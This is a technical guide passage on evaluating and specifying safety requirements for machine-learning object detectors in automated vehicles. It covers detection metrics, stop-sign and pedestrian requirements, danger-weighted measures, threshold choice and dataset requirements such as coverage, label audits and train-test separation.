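If a detector misses 50 of 1,000 signs and reports 25 false positives in 5,000 images, its miss rate is 5% and it produces 0.005 false positives per image (FPPI). At ten frames per second, that is 180 false positives an hour. The log-average miss rate (LAMR) reduces the curve of miss rate against FPPI to one number, the geometric mean of the miss rates at several points, conventionally nine between 0.01 and 1 FPPI. With three points and miss rates of 40%, 20% and 10%, the LAMR is (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 20%. A detector with a miss rate of 20% at all three points has the same LAMR, although it misses half as many objects at the lowest FPPI. Much of the conventional range is also useless in a vehicle, since 1 FPPI at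 30 frames per second means 108,000 false positives an hour.

Localisation error is the distance between the predicted and the true position, averaged over the N objects that the detector found:

mean error = (1/N) × Σ √(Δx² + Δz²)

Δx is the error to the side and Δz is the error along the road. A pedestrian placed 0.3 metres too far left and 0.4 metres too far away counts as an error of 0.5 metres. The error is the same if the pedestrian is placed 0.4 metres too close instead of too far away, although that is usually safer. The mean excludes missed objects, so a detector can lower its mean error by failing to detect distant ones.

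Calibration error measures whether confidence scores can serve as probabilities. Testers sort the detections into groups by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its detections that are correct:

calibration error = Σ (share of detections in group) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 detections have an average score of 0.95 and 90% of them are correct, while the other 400 have an average score of 0.60 and 70% of them are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. A detector with a low calibration error may still not be useful. If 70% of its detections are correct and it scores them all 0.70, its calibration error is zero, but no threshold can separate the correct detections from the false ones. Missed objects have no score, so they don't affect the calibration error.

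### What an mAP of 0.90 guarantees

Hawkins's requirement MLR1 sets the combined limit for a stop-sign detector at a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For a single class, this is the same as average precision (AP). MLR1 does not specify the intersection over union (IoU) at which a predicted box counts as a correct detection, so the AP it requires is not fully defined.

Even with a fixed IoU, meeting MLR1 does not establish that a detector meets SR1, which requires detection in 95% of frames. For example, two detectors might be tested on 1,000 frames that each show one stop sign within 80 metres and 10,000 frames without a sign. Detector A finds 920 signs, reports no phantoms, and misses the other 80 at any threshold. Detector B finds 980 signs and reports 64 phantoms, spread evenly through its ranking, so its precision is about 0.939 at every threshold.

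| Detector | Signs found | Phantoms | Recall | AP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, lowest threshold | 920 | 0 | 92% | 0.92 |
| B, lowest threshold | 980 | 64 | 98% | 0.98 × 0.939 = 0.92 |
| B, stricter threshold | 735 | 48 | 73.5% | 0.92 |

All three rows satisfy MLR1. Detector A fails SR1 at every threshold. Detector B meets SR1 at its lowest threshold, where phantoms appear in 0.64% of the frames without a sign, within the 1% that SR2 allows. At the stricter threshold, it misses more than a quarter of the signs.

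Precision cannot exceed 1, so AP cannot exceed the highest recall that a detector reaches. An AP of 0.90 therefore guarantees only that recall is at least 0.90 at some threshold. Raising MLR1 to 0.95 would guarantee a threshold with recall of at least 0.95, but the vehicle might not use that threshold, and the number of phantoms there might be unacceptable.

AP also depends on how many empty frames the testers include. If they use 100,000 frames without a sign instead of 10,000, detector B reports 640 phantoms, and its precision falls to 0.605 and its AP to 0.59. It then fails MLR1, although it finds signs just as well as before and reports phantoms at the same rate per frame.

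The confusion between AP and recall also appears in published safety calculations. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues treat a pedestrian detector's AP of 90.2% as its probability of detecting a pedestrian in any given frame. They then calculate a success rate of 97.3% for a vehicle that requires detections in two of three independent frames. The same reasoning would give 98.2% for detector B. Its recall at the stricter threshold is 73.5%, so the correct result is 82.7%, which still assumes that the frames are independent.

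A replacement for MLR1 should fix the operating point and limit each kind of error separately:

> At the confidence threshold set for the vehicle, the ML model shall detect stop signs on the planned path in at least 95% of frames taken between 80 and 50 metres from the sign. It shall report a stop sign in at most 1% of frames without one. Both limits apply in each partial domain.

These limits are development targets, like the per-frame thresholds for lane detection. The limit on missed signs still applies. Developers can still use mAP to choose between training methods, where a quick overall comparison is enough.

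### From box overlap to metres

SR3 requires the component to place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position, whereas AP judges position by the overlap of boxes in the image. The two are only loosely related because the width of a sign in pixels depends on its distance:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × width in metres / distance in metres

Suppose a vehicle estimates its distance from a sign using the width of the predicted bounding box. With a focal length of 1,400 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide is 21 pixels wide at 50 metres. If the predicted box lies within the true one but is one pixel narrower and one pixel shorter, the IoU is 20² / 21² = 0.91, which most benchmarks would count as an excellent hit. But the estimated distance is 52.5 metres, and the 2.5-metre error is twice what SR3 allows. A box 15 pixels wide and high still has an IoU of 0.51, but gives a distance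 20 metres too long.

A box of the right size that is 1.2 metres too far left does not overlap the true box, so it fails any overlap threshold. A 1.2-metre error in distance, however, gives an IoU of (d / (d + 1.2))², where d is the true distance. This is 0.80 at 10 metres, 0.95 at 50 metres and 0.97 at 80 metres, so no single IoU threshold matches SR3.

Hawkins recognises the gap and asks developers to calculate distances from the video images, then show that a box whose overlap is too small also violates SR3. This would show only that MLR1 is no stricter than necessary. Safety depends on the converse, that every box which violates SR3 also fails the overlap test, and the one-pixel example is a counterexample to this at any common IoU threshold. If a vehicle instead obtains distances from a stereo camera, a laser scanner or a map, testers have to measure the position error in metres after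 that step.

### Requirements for a pedestrian crossing

The pattern behind SR1 to SR3 is older than ISO/PAS 8800. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, started from a single vehicle-level requirement, that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Their car drives on British roads in daylight, with a stereo camera that records 30 frames per second. They gave the detector three performance requirements, each with a reason:

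- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position. At 60 km/h, the car has to decide by this point if it is to stop comfortably. "Close" means within one metre, because the detector has to assume that anyone there intends to cross.
- It misses no pedestrian in more than 1 in 5 frames. Limited computing power may prevent it from finding everyone in every frame, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame.
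- It determines each position to within 50 centimetres, which they judged a sufficient safety margin.

Two more requirements are that performance stay the same throughout the ODD and despite defined component failures, such as a scratched lens. Five years later, Hawkins used the same three quantities for stop signs.

The 50-metre threshold does not follow from the reason given for it. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 60 km/h stops in three seconds and covers 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in that time only if it did not slow down. The threshold is still reasonable, since stopping from 60 km/h within 50 metres requires only half the assumed deceleration (2.8 m/s²), but a reviewer who checked only the number would miss the error in its justification.

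Unlike SR1, the frame requirement applies to each pedestrian separately, but it does not specify the length of the sequence. If the limit of one miss in five frames is applied over a whole second, it permits six misses in a row, but the next component tolerates only single-frame changes. The reason given for the requirement therefore supports a stricter rule of at most one miss in any five consecutive frames.

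Gauerhof and colleagues had no software pipeline for testing the frame requirement, so they reported the log-average miss rate (LAMR) of an experimental detector. It was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels high. For unobstructed pedestrians it was 47% at heights of 50 to 75 pixels and 8% at 100 to 200 pixels. With the 1,400-pixel focal length assumed earlier, a person 1.75 metres tall is 49 pixels high at 50 metres. The requirement therefore applies to pedestrians at the bottom of the size range, where the detector was weakest, and the overall figure of 29% understates their miss rate. None of these figures shows whether the detector meets the 1-in-5-frames requirement, because LAMR averages over many thresholds.

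### Weighting errors by danger

Standard measures count a missed car 10 metres ahead and one 80 metres ahead as equal errors. The simplest correction is to weight each object by the inverse of its distance. With cars at 10, 40 and 80 metres, the weights are 0.1, 0.025 and 0.0125. If the detector misses one car, ordinary recall is 67% whichever car it is. Weighted recall is 91% if it misses the farthest car, but 27% if it misses the nearest.

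Distance is a crude indicator of danger. A car 20 metres ahead that is 2 metres per second slower than the automated vehicle leaves 10 seconds until a collision. A stationary car 60 metres ahead leaves 3 seconds if the automated vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second. Time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, ranks the two correctly. It has to be combined with the planned path, since a parked car beside the road may have a short time to collision without being in the way.

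Several measures combine such factors. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), first presented at a conference in 2020, considers an object's speed, orientation, distance, size and potential damage, and how quickly the system detects it. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together and includes a model of injury severity. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) measures the error at the corners of a box instead of its centre, because planning depends on how much clearance there is. Its measure also leaves out occluded objects. A safety requirement that adopts this filter should limit it, because it could otherwise exclude a child half hidden behind a parked van.

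Position errors can also receive weights. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, require the predicted box to cover the real object completely as seen from the car, and to be no farther away. Their score for one detected object is

USC = (share of the object's image area that the box covers) × (distance ratio)

The distance ratio is the geometric mean of true distance / max(predicted distance, true distance), taken over the nearest point and the two outermost visible corners. If a truck is 10 metres long and its rear is 20 metres ahead, a box placed 2 metres too near and one placed 2 metres too far both have an IoU of 0.67 and a localisation error of 2 metres. The near box scores 1, but the far box scores 0.75 because it covers about 83% of the truck's image and has a distance ratio of 0.91. Anyone implementing the score should use the formula from this paper, because a misprint in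 the team's 2026 follow-up removes the penalty for boxes that are too far away.

A planner-based measure quantifies how much detection errors change the car's driving. Testers run the planning software once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then average the distance between the two planned paths. If the paths differ by 0, 0.5 and 1 metre at three successive points, the average displacement is 0.5 metres. Missing a car on a side road does not increase this average if the car has no effect on the plan.

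### Testing the measures against driving outcomes

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, carried out the first direct comparison. They trained eight types of laser-based detector and saved each one halfway through and at the end of training, giving 16 detectors. They tested each one on 36 simulated urban routes of about 1.5 kilometres, with the same planner and the same confidence threshold of 0.3, and calculated how closely each measure tracked the number of collisions. Liao and colleagues made a similar comparison with 12 fine-tuned versions of one camera-based detector. They ran each version in 100 simulations in which a car with automatic emergency braking encountered pedestrians.

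The table shows the strength of each measure's correlation with collisions, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) is named after a public collection of recorded drives. Half of the score is mAP, and the other half is the accuracy of position, size, heading, speed and other attributes.

| Test | Measure | Correlation with collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schreier and colleagues, 16 detectors | mAP | 0.903 |
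| | NDS | 0.907 |
| | mAP weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 |
| | Average displacement of the planned path | 0.770 |
| Liao and colleagues, 12 detectors | mAP | 0.699 |
| | NDS | 0.806 |
| | USC, mean over classes | 0.814 |
| | Mean of NDS and USC | 0.925 |

Weighting by distance or by direction of error improved the prediction of collisions in both tests. The planner-based measure did worse than plain mAP, although it comes closest to measuring the effect on driving. However, distance weighting favours detectors that make the car drive defensively. This lowered the correlation with the overall driving score, which includes how much of the route the car completed.

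Both tests are too small to establish the ranking. With 12 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for the NDS correlation of 0.806 is about 0.43 to 0.94, which includes the best result in the table. Liao and colleagues were also testing their own measure. Both groups compared detectors of widely varying quality, and a measure that can tell poor detectors from good ones may not distinguish between two good ones.

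More recent work tests whether training with such weights improves a detector. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. They added it to the training of SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans a path. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while NDS fell from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer choosing by NDS would have kept the version with more collisions. However, the collision rates come from recorded drives, in which other road users cannot react to the car.

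Testing a driving model on recorded drives has a serious limitation. *iPad* (2025) compared saved versions of a driving model and found that their scores for collisions and time to collision on recorded drives correlated negatively with their performance in an interactive simulation. The paper attributes this to the fact that recorded road users, unlike real ones, do not react.

The same research by Liao and colleagues also shows that the choice of measure can change an engineering decision. They compared a detector that uses only the car's own laser scanner with one that also receives data from roadside scanners. The roadside data raised the mAP from 57.0 to 67.5 under ordinary IoU, but only from 55.1 to 55.8 under the weighted IoU. The detector with roadside data tended to place objects slightly too far from the car.

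Two studies of complete driving models support the findings of the detector tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant relationship between a model's deviation from a human driver's path and its driving score in simulation (rank correlation −0.36). A composite score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which covers collisions, time to collision and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight models, but the model it ranked third came fifth in simulated driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) weighted errors by the model's uncertainty and reached a correlation of 0.69, 0.08 higher than earlier measures. Two older measures, designed to predict whether a car completes its route, had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the broader driving score.

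None of this establishes which score is good enough. A correlation shows only that vehicles whose detectors score better tend to crash less. Liao and colleagues leave setting a deployment threshold to future work, and both *EPSM* and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* state that their scores cannot guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

### Assumptions about the planner

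Every weight depends on an assumption about what the car will do. Ignoring vehicles in the next lane, for example, means assuming that the planner will not change lanes. A planner-based measure is tied to one planner, and a software update can make a previously harmless detection error dangerous. Schreier and colleagues list this as a limitation of their results, because another planner might rely on other properties of the detected objects. A supplier who develops a detector for several car makers may not know the planner at all.

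Unweighted measures don't avoid the problem, however, because they assume that every object matters equally, and no planner treats objects that way. Weights based on physics also depend more on how hard a car can brake than on its software. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this approach to rate each perception error by the effort needed to avoid a collision, without running a planner. A car at 20 metres per second that detects a stationary obstacle at 40 metres instead of 80 has to brake at 5 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s², whichever planner it uses.

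This answers the objection for braking on a given path, but less well for lane changes and swerves, where the objects that matter depend on the planner. Requirements can avoid part of this difficulty by using danger to define groups rather than weights. For example, a requirement might set one minimum recall for pedestrians on or near any path the car could take within four seconds, and a lower minimum for other pedestrians. As with partial domains, separate minimums prevent hits in the second group from hiding misses in the first, as they could in a weighted average. The groups also make the assumption about the planner explicit, so engineers know what to check when the planner changes.

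### Choosing the operating point

Si and colleagues associate recall with safety and precision with comfort, and would give recall more weight. This division is too simple, because braking for an object that isn't there is also a hazard. Hawkins chooses the candidate model with the best trade-off between missed and false detections and asks developers to consider the consequences of each, but he doesn't quantify those consequences.

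The calculation should count errors that affect the vehicle, such as missed signs and unnecessary stops, rather than errors in individual frames. Suppose one in 50 missed stop signs leads to a crash, one in 500 unnecessary stops causes a rear-end collision, and the crash is ten times as harmful as the collision. If a rear-end collision counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed sign causes an average of 10/50 = 0.2 units and an unnecessary stop 1/500 = 0.002, a ratio of 100 to 1. The next table shows invented test results per 100,000 miles, in which the car passes 10,000 stop signs.

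| Confidence threshold | Missed signs | Phantom stops | Total harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 400 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 120 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 30 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 4.01 |

A threshold of 0.5 causes the least harm, although it is uncertain exactly how much more harmful a missed sign is than a phantom stop. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 90 phantom stops and prevents 3 misses, or 30 phantom stops per miss prevented. Lowering it further to 0.3 adds 560 phantom stops per miss prevented. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore the best of the three if a missed sign is between 30 and 560 times as harmful as a phantom stop, so a team can choose it without agreeing on whether the ratio is 50 or 200.

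Engineers should first discard every threshold that breaks a limit from the vehicle-level analysis, then choose the one with the least total harm from the rest. With a cost ratio of 10, a threshold of 0.7 would minimise total harm, but it causes four missed signs per 100,000 miles, and the earlier stop-sign example allowed only one. If the vehicle-level analysis also allowed at most one phantom stop per 1,000 miles, no threshold in the table would pass, and the engineers would have to improve the model or add another source of information.

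If the network's scores were well calibrated, engineers could calculate the threshold from the harm each kind of error causes. Let p be the probability that a sign is there, and count a missed sign as 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. Stopping then causes less expected harm than driving on when p × 100 > (1 − p) × 1, so the car should stop whenever p exceeds about 1%. But Si and colleagues warn that a network's confidence does not match the real probability of a correct prediction. A score for one frame is also not the probability that a sign exists after 20 frames. Engineers therefore have to choose the threshold from measured errors and repeat the measurement after each retraining. A retrained model may have the same AP as the old one but miss more signs at the old threshold because its scores have shifted.

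## Writing and checking dataset requirements

A detector's 95% recall on a test set applies to the road only if the test images resemble what the vehicle's camera will record, their labels are correct, and the network was not trained on the same scenes. Dataset requirements state these conditions in a form that can be checked.

### From safety requirement to dataset requirement

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to analyse what could be wrong with their datasets and to trace each dataset requirement back to a safety requirement. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) divide the dataset life cycle into requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. They carry out a safety analysis in each of the first three phases because a sound plan can still go wrong during labelling.

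For the stop-sign detector, the work could proceed like this:

1. The engineers start from the safety requirement. The detector must find stop signs between 80 and 50 metres away, on dry urban roads in daylight.
2. They derive a first demand, that the data contain stop signs at these distances and in these conditions.
3. They analyse what could be wrong with such data. Cars queuing at junctions may supply most of the frames, all showing signs that are much too close.
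4. They specify a countermeasure, for example at most 20 frames per sign and drive, with at least half of them taken from 50 to 80 metres away.
5. They verify the result by calculating the distances from recorded positions and counting the frames.

Without the third step, a handful of distant signs among thousands of near ones would satisfy the demand.

ISO/PAS 8800 lists dataset properties to support the analysis, and Abbaspour and colleagues report nine of them. The meanings below follow their working definitions rather than the text of the standard, and the examples use stop signs.

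| Property | Meaning | Example of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Labels are correct to a known degree | A labeller boxes only half of a sign |
| Completeness | The data cover the ODD, and no metadata are missing | The car drives at night, but all images show daylight |
| Correctness | The data correspond to the real world | An image generator draws stop signs with seven sides |
| Independence | No information leaks between training and test data | Alternate frames of one video go into each set |
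| Integrity | Storage and processing have not corrupted the data | A script shrinks the images but not the box coordinates |
| Representativeness | Conditions occur about as often as in the ODD | Most images come from one sunny week |
| Temporality | The data are still current | The images predate a new sign design |
| Traceability | Engineers can reconstruct how they used the data | Nobody knows which labels trained the released model |
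| Verifiability | Someone can check the data objectively | "Heavy rain" has no definition, so two checkers count differently |

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A dataset with the same number of images of every condition is complete, but fog is far more common in it than in ordinary driving. A dataset that matches ordinary driving is representative, but it may contain no images of fog at dusk. Training data mainly need to be complete, while a test set needs to be representative if engineers use it to calculate an overall failure rate.

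### Searching for weaknesses with guidewords

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a systematic search for weaknesses. As *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains, a team divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and lists each node's attributes. The team then combines every attribute with guidewords such as "no", "less" or "other than". Each meaningful combination is a possible deviation from what the designers intended.

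For a dataset, the nodes are activities such as recording and labelling. A study of the stop-sign data might include these rows, with illustrative numbers:

| Guideword and attribute | Deviation | Effect on the detector | Resulting requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No (light) | No stop signs at night | Misses signs at night | At least 200 different stop signs at night |
| Less (distance) | Few signs beyond 50 m | Detects signs too late | Half of the frames from 50 to 80 m |
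| More (frames per sign) | 3,000 frames of one sign | Memorises that sign | At most 20 frames per sign and drive |
| As well as (surroundings) | Every sign stands beside a stop line | Reacts to the line instead of the sign | Include signs without lines and lines without signs |
| Part of (box) | Boxes cover only the visible part of a sign | Misjudges the sign's position | Boxes cover the whole sign |
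| Other than (class) | Labellers mark signs printed on advertising boards as real | Causes phantom stops | Labelling guide gives such signs a separate class |
| Early (recording date) | Recordings predate a camera change | Performs worse with the new camera | Metadata include the camera version |

The case in the "as well as" row is the hardest to find by other methods, because counting images by weather, light or distance would not reveal it. The result still depends on the team's experience. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, a 2020 review, cites an earlier adaptation of HAZOP for computer vision that includes a catalogue of known critical situations. A team can compare its own list with this catalogue.

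Abbaspour and colleagues call HAZOP labour-intensive and qualitative, and combine it with three other methods. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a hazard, such as missing a pedestrian at night, to possible causes in the data. Failure mode and effects analysis traces what happens if each production step, such as labelling, fails. System-theoretic process analysis identifies unsafe interactions, such as when the distribution of the data changes and nobody adapts the training. The team still has to decide which deviations matter most and should rank them by their effect on the permitted number of missed signs.

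### Hawkins's five requirements

Hawkins writes five data requirements for his traffic-sign example and describes how the developers check them. The developers' dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign.

| | Requirement | Check in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DR1 | Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | Different camera, but comparable performance and identical resolution |
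| DR2 | All signs in the images exist on UK roads | Developers removed irrelevant German signs |
| DR3 | Each box contains the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden | Trained labellers and random samples |
| DR4 | Every sign in the UK regulations has equally many samples | Developers merged rare wildlife warnings and left out surplus speed limits |
| DR5 | Samples exist for each viable combination of conditions | Developers found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images |

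Identical resolution is not enough to satisfy DR1. With the focal length of 1,400 pixels assumed earlier, a stop sign 80 metres away is 13 pixels wide. A wide-angle lens with half the focal length makes it 7 pixels wide at the same resolution. Hawkins mentions the mounting position in a footnote to DR1, but his check does not include it. A testable version of DR1 would give ranges for focal length in pixels, mounting height, exposure and the width of a sign at 80 metres.

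DR2 excludes foreign signs but doesn't ensure that British ones are included, so a dataset containing only stop signs would meet it. A German dataset with the German signs removed would still lack the signs found in Britain but not in Germany. Stop signs look alike in both countries, but they usually stand on the right in Germany and on the left in Britain, and a network may learn where to expect them. Mirroring the images would move the signs but also reverse their lettering. German images can still be useful for training, but the test images for a British ODD should come from British roads. Otherwise, the tests can't show whether the difference in position matters.

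The images also need to show whole street scenes. Hawkins does not name the collection, but its size and number of classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public dataset of 51,839 images in 43 classes. Each image is cropped closely around one sign, and there are about 30 frames of each physical sign. If the example uses this dataset, it can test whether a network distinguishes a stop sign from a speed limit sign, but not whether the network finds a 13-pixel stop sign in a full camera frame, as SR1 requires at 80 metres, or how often it reports a sign where there is none, which SR2 limits. Requiring uncropped frames with known distances would prevent this mismatch.

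DR3 sets no upper limit on the size of a box, so a box around the entire image satisfies it. A limit should be derived from the position requirement. If the vehicle estimates distance from the width of the box, the 1.2-metre error that SR3 allows corresponds to about half a pixel of box width at 50 metres. No one draws boxes that precisely by hand, so the reference distances should come from a surveyed map or a laser scanner.

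DR4's equal counts help during training, because they give the network enough examples of rare signs, but they distort the results when used in a test set. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of stop signs and mistakes 1% of other signs for stop signs. On a test set with 100 signs from each of 43 classes, it correctly identifies 95 stop signs and mislabels 42 other signs as stop signs, a precision of 69%. If only one sign in 500 on the road is a stop sign, it correctly identifies 19 stop signs and mislabels about 100 other signs per 10,000 signs, a precision of 16%. Hawkins also advises against balancing the verification data in this way.

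The developers met DR4 partly by merging classes, which changes what the network learns to distinguish. Merging deer and cattle warnings is harmless if the car responds to both in the same way, but merging "stop" with "give way" would be dangerous. A better requirement sets a minimum number of different physical signs for each class, based on the consequences of missing a sign in that class, and keeps all the surplus images that help.

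### Covering the combinations

DR5 refers to a list of six conditions. Rain, fog and glare angle have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to it have three:

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations

With 43 sign classes, this makes 74,304 combinations for about 52,000 images. Even if every image showed a different combination, about 22,000 would be missing. Hawkins reports only a shortage of heavy-rain images, so the developers either ruled out many combinations as not viable or checked a weaker requirement than DR5.

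Suppose the team decides that neither sun glare nor bright light occurs in medium or heavy rain or fog, and that sun glare does not occur in the dark. Four pairs of rain and fog levels are then clear enough for glare, with 9 possible settings of glare and light each. The other 12 pairs allow only two settings, normal light or darkness without glare. Obscuration and damage multiply the result by 9:

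(4 × 9 + 12 × 2) × 9 = 540 combinations

Every rule needs a justification, because an incorrect rule removes a real danger from the test. These rules exclude low sun during a heavy shower, which happens in practice. They also omit glare from headlights at night.

Pairwise coverage reduces the number much further. It requires every viable pair of values, such as heavy rain and a severely damaged sign, to occur together in at least one combination. Under the rules above, 22 combinations are enough:

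- 12 cover the pairs of rain and fog in which at least one is medium or heavy.
- 9 combine each glare angle with each level of obscuration in clearer weather.
- 1 covers bright light without glare.

Engineers can distribute the remaining values so that these 22 contain all 164 viable pairs. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the images are spread evenly and that the developers hold back 20% of them for internal testing, as Hawkins describes.

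| Coverage | Combinations | With 43 classes | Images for each | Test images for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 1,728 | 74,304 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Viable only | 540 | 23,220 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Viable pairs | 22 | 946 | 55 | 11 |

Pairwise coverage can miss dangers that arise from three conditions together, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light, an example named by Hawkins's domain experts. A pairwise set might contain fog with low light, fog with obscured signs and low light with obscured signs, but never all three at once. Covering every viable combination of fog, light and obscuration takes at least 30 combinations. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) recommends covering combinations of n conditions at a time and raising n only where safety depends on it.

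Their method also uses the detector's results to find gaps. They divide the ODD into subgroups o, which correspond to partial domains such as "rain at night", and weight the average loss in each by how often it occurs:

total risk = Σ p(o) × R(o)

A good total can hide a failure in a rare subgroup, so the method also sets a minimum performance for each subgroup, to be met with a stated probability. Moustafa and colleagues argue that poor coverage of a rare subgroup can greatly raise the total risk. They support this with an expression that divides by p(o), but the total multiplies the risk by the same p(o), so the two cancel. A subgroup's frequency in the training data affects how well the detector performs on it, but its weight in the total should be its frequency on the road.

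The method distinguishes a data gap, where there are too few samples to judge performance, from a confirmed performance gap. Suppose the required recall is 90%. If a detector finds 8 of 10 signs in rain at night, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%, and the team needs more test images to judge whether the detector meets the requirement. If it finds 160 of 200, the interval runs from 74% to 85%, entirely below the requirement, and the model needs better training data or a different design. Moustafa and colleagues propose then generating synthetic images for the gap, retraining the model and testing it again. They present the method as a concept and report no experiment with it.

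### Auditing the labels

In Hawkins, the developers check DR3 by drawing random samples from the labelled data. This finds badly drawn boxes, but it misses signs that nobody labelled unless someone searches whole images for them.

Missing labels can reverse a test result. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 stop signs, but the labellers overlooked 50 that are hard to see. The detector misses 40 of these 50 and 40 of the 950 labelled signs. The measured recall is 910 / 950 = 95.8%, which passes a threshold of 95%. The true recall is 920 / 1,000 = 92%, which fails it. The 10 unlabelled signs that the detector finds are also counted as phantom detections.

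Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured label errors in four public datasets, including two of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. To relabel the images, annotators marked every possible object, with three passes per image, and drew boxes. At least 11 people then classified each object. Experts audited the original and new labels on 600 random images per dataset, except for Cityscapes, where they audited all 500 validation images. The original labels lacked 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The new labels still lacked 11.6% and 3.8%.

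KITTI's figure is so high partly because its creators deliberately left some regions unlabelled. The definition of an error makes an even larger difference, as the KITTI results show. All percentages are relative to the number of original labels.

| Error in KITTI | All objects, class probability at least 50% | At least 40 pixels high, class probability at least 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing label | 57.4% | 2.4% |
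| Misaligned box | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% |

The class probability comes from the annotators' votes. With a focal length of 1,400 pixels, a stop sign is 40 pixels high at 26 metres, so an audit using the stricter definition in the right-hand column, with its 40-pixel limit, would ignore every sign at the distances that matter for braking. A label requirement therefore has to use the same distances as the performance requirement, for example: "Of the stop signs 50 to 80 metres away, at most 1% shall lack a label." If auditors search randomly chosen images and find that the first 299 such signs all have labels, they can claim with 95% confidence that the dataset meets this requirement, provided the signs are independent of one another.

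The corrected labels also changed detector scores. On KITTI, the average precision of YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on the original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that takes its classes from text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. This moved Grounding DINO from fourth to first on KITTI, although Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable across the datasets. One likely reason for these changes is that detectors trained on incomplete labels learned to miss the same objects the labellers missed. A team that chose its detector by the old KITTI scores might have chosen the wrong one.

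Automated searches for label errors find only some of them. The best method in one comparison, which was also the simplest, ranks detections that match no label by the detector's confidence. At its best threshold, it found 62% of the errors in KITTI and 44% in Cityscapes, and in Cityscapes only 28% of its alarms were real errors. *AutoVDC* (2025), which uses models that process both images and text, identified 39 errors in KITTI's test data, including vans labelled as cars and boxes around objects that are almost completely hidden. Such tools are useful for finding errors to repair, but the number they find is not an estimate of the total.

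*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research group as the four-dataset study, found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. It also showed that poor annotators can introduce more errors than they remove when correcting labels. The audit should therefore be repeated on the corrected labels.

Annotators sometimes disagree because an object is ambiguous. If 7 of 11 people call a distant figure a pedestrian and 4 call it a cyclist, the image may not contain enough information to decide. With 11 votes, the 95% interval for the share who would say "pedestrian" is 35% to 85%, so Penquitt and colleagues collected 11 more votes for ambiguous objects. They also found that when the software proposed a class in Cityscapes, people were 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose it. They found no such effect in KITTI. Auditors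 should therefore classify objects without seeing the existing label.

The requirement should also state how to handle ambiguous objects. Deleting them makes the test easier by removing cases where the detector is likely to fail. Under a cautious rule, if at least, say, a quarter of the annotators saw a pedestrian, missing the figure counts as a missed pedestrian, but detecting it does not count as a false detection.

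### Separating training and test data

A network can score well on a test image because it was trained on a nearly identical one. Suppose a dataset contains 30 frames of each sign and the developers set aside a random 20% of the images for testing. The probability that all 30 frames of a sign remain in the training data is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%, so almost every sign appears in both the training and test data. Hawkins's developers set aside 20% of the images in each class, and he does not mention grouping the images by sign. The people who later verify the model create their own dataset independently, but this helps only if they also record different signs.

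Software can find near-duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short code that describes the coarse pattern of light and dark in an image. Similar images have similar codes. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study that used this method to look for leakage in KITTI and another driving dataset. However, a hash may miss two photographs of the same junction at noon and at dusk, or flag images of two different motorways in fog as near-duplicates. The check should also use the images' recorded positions.

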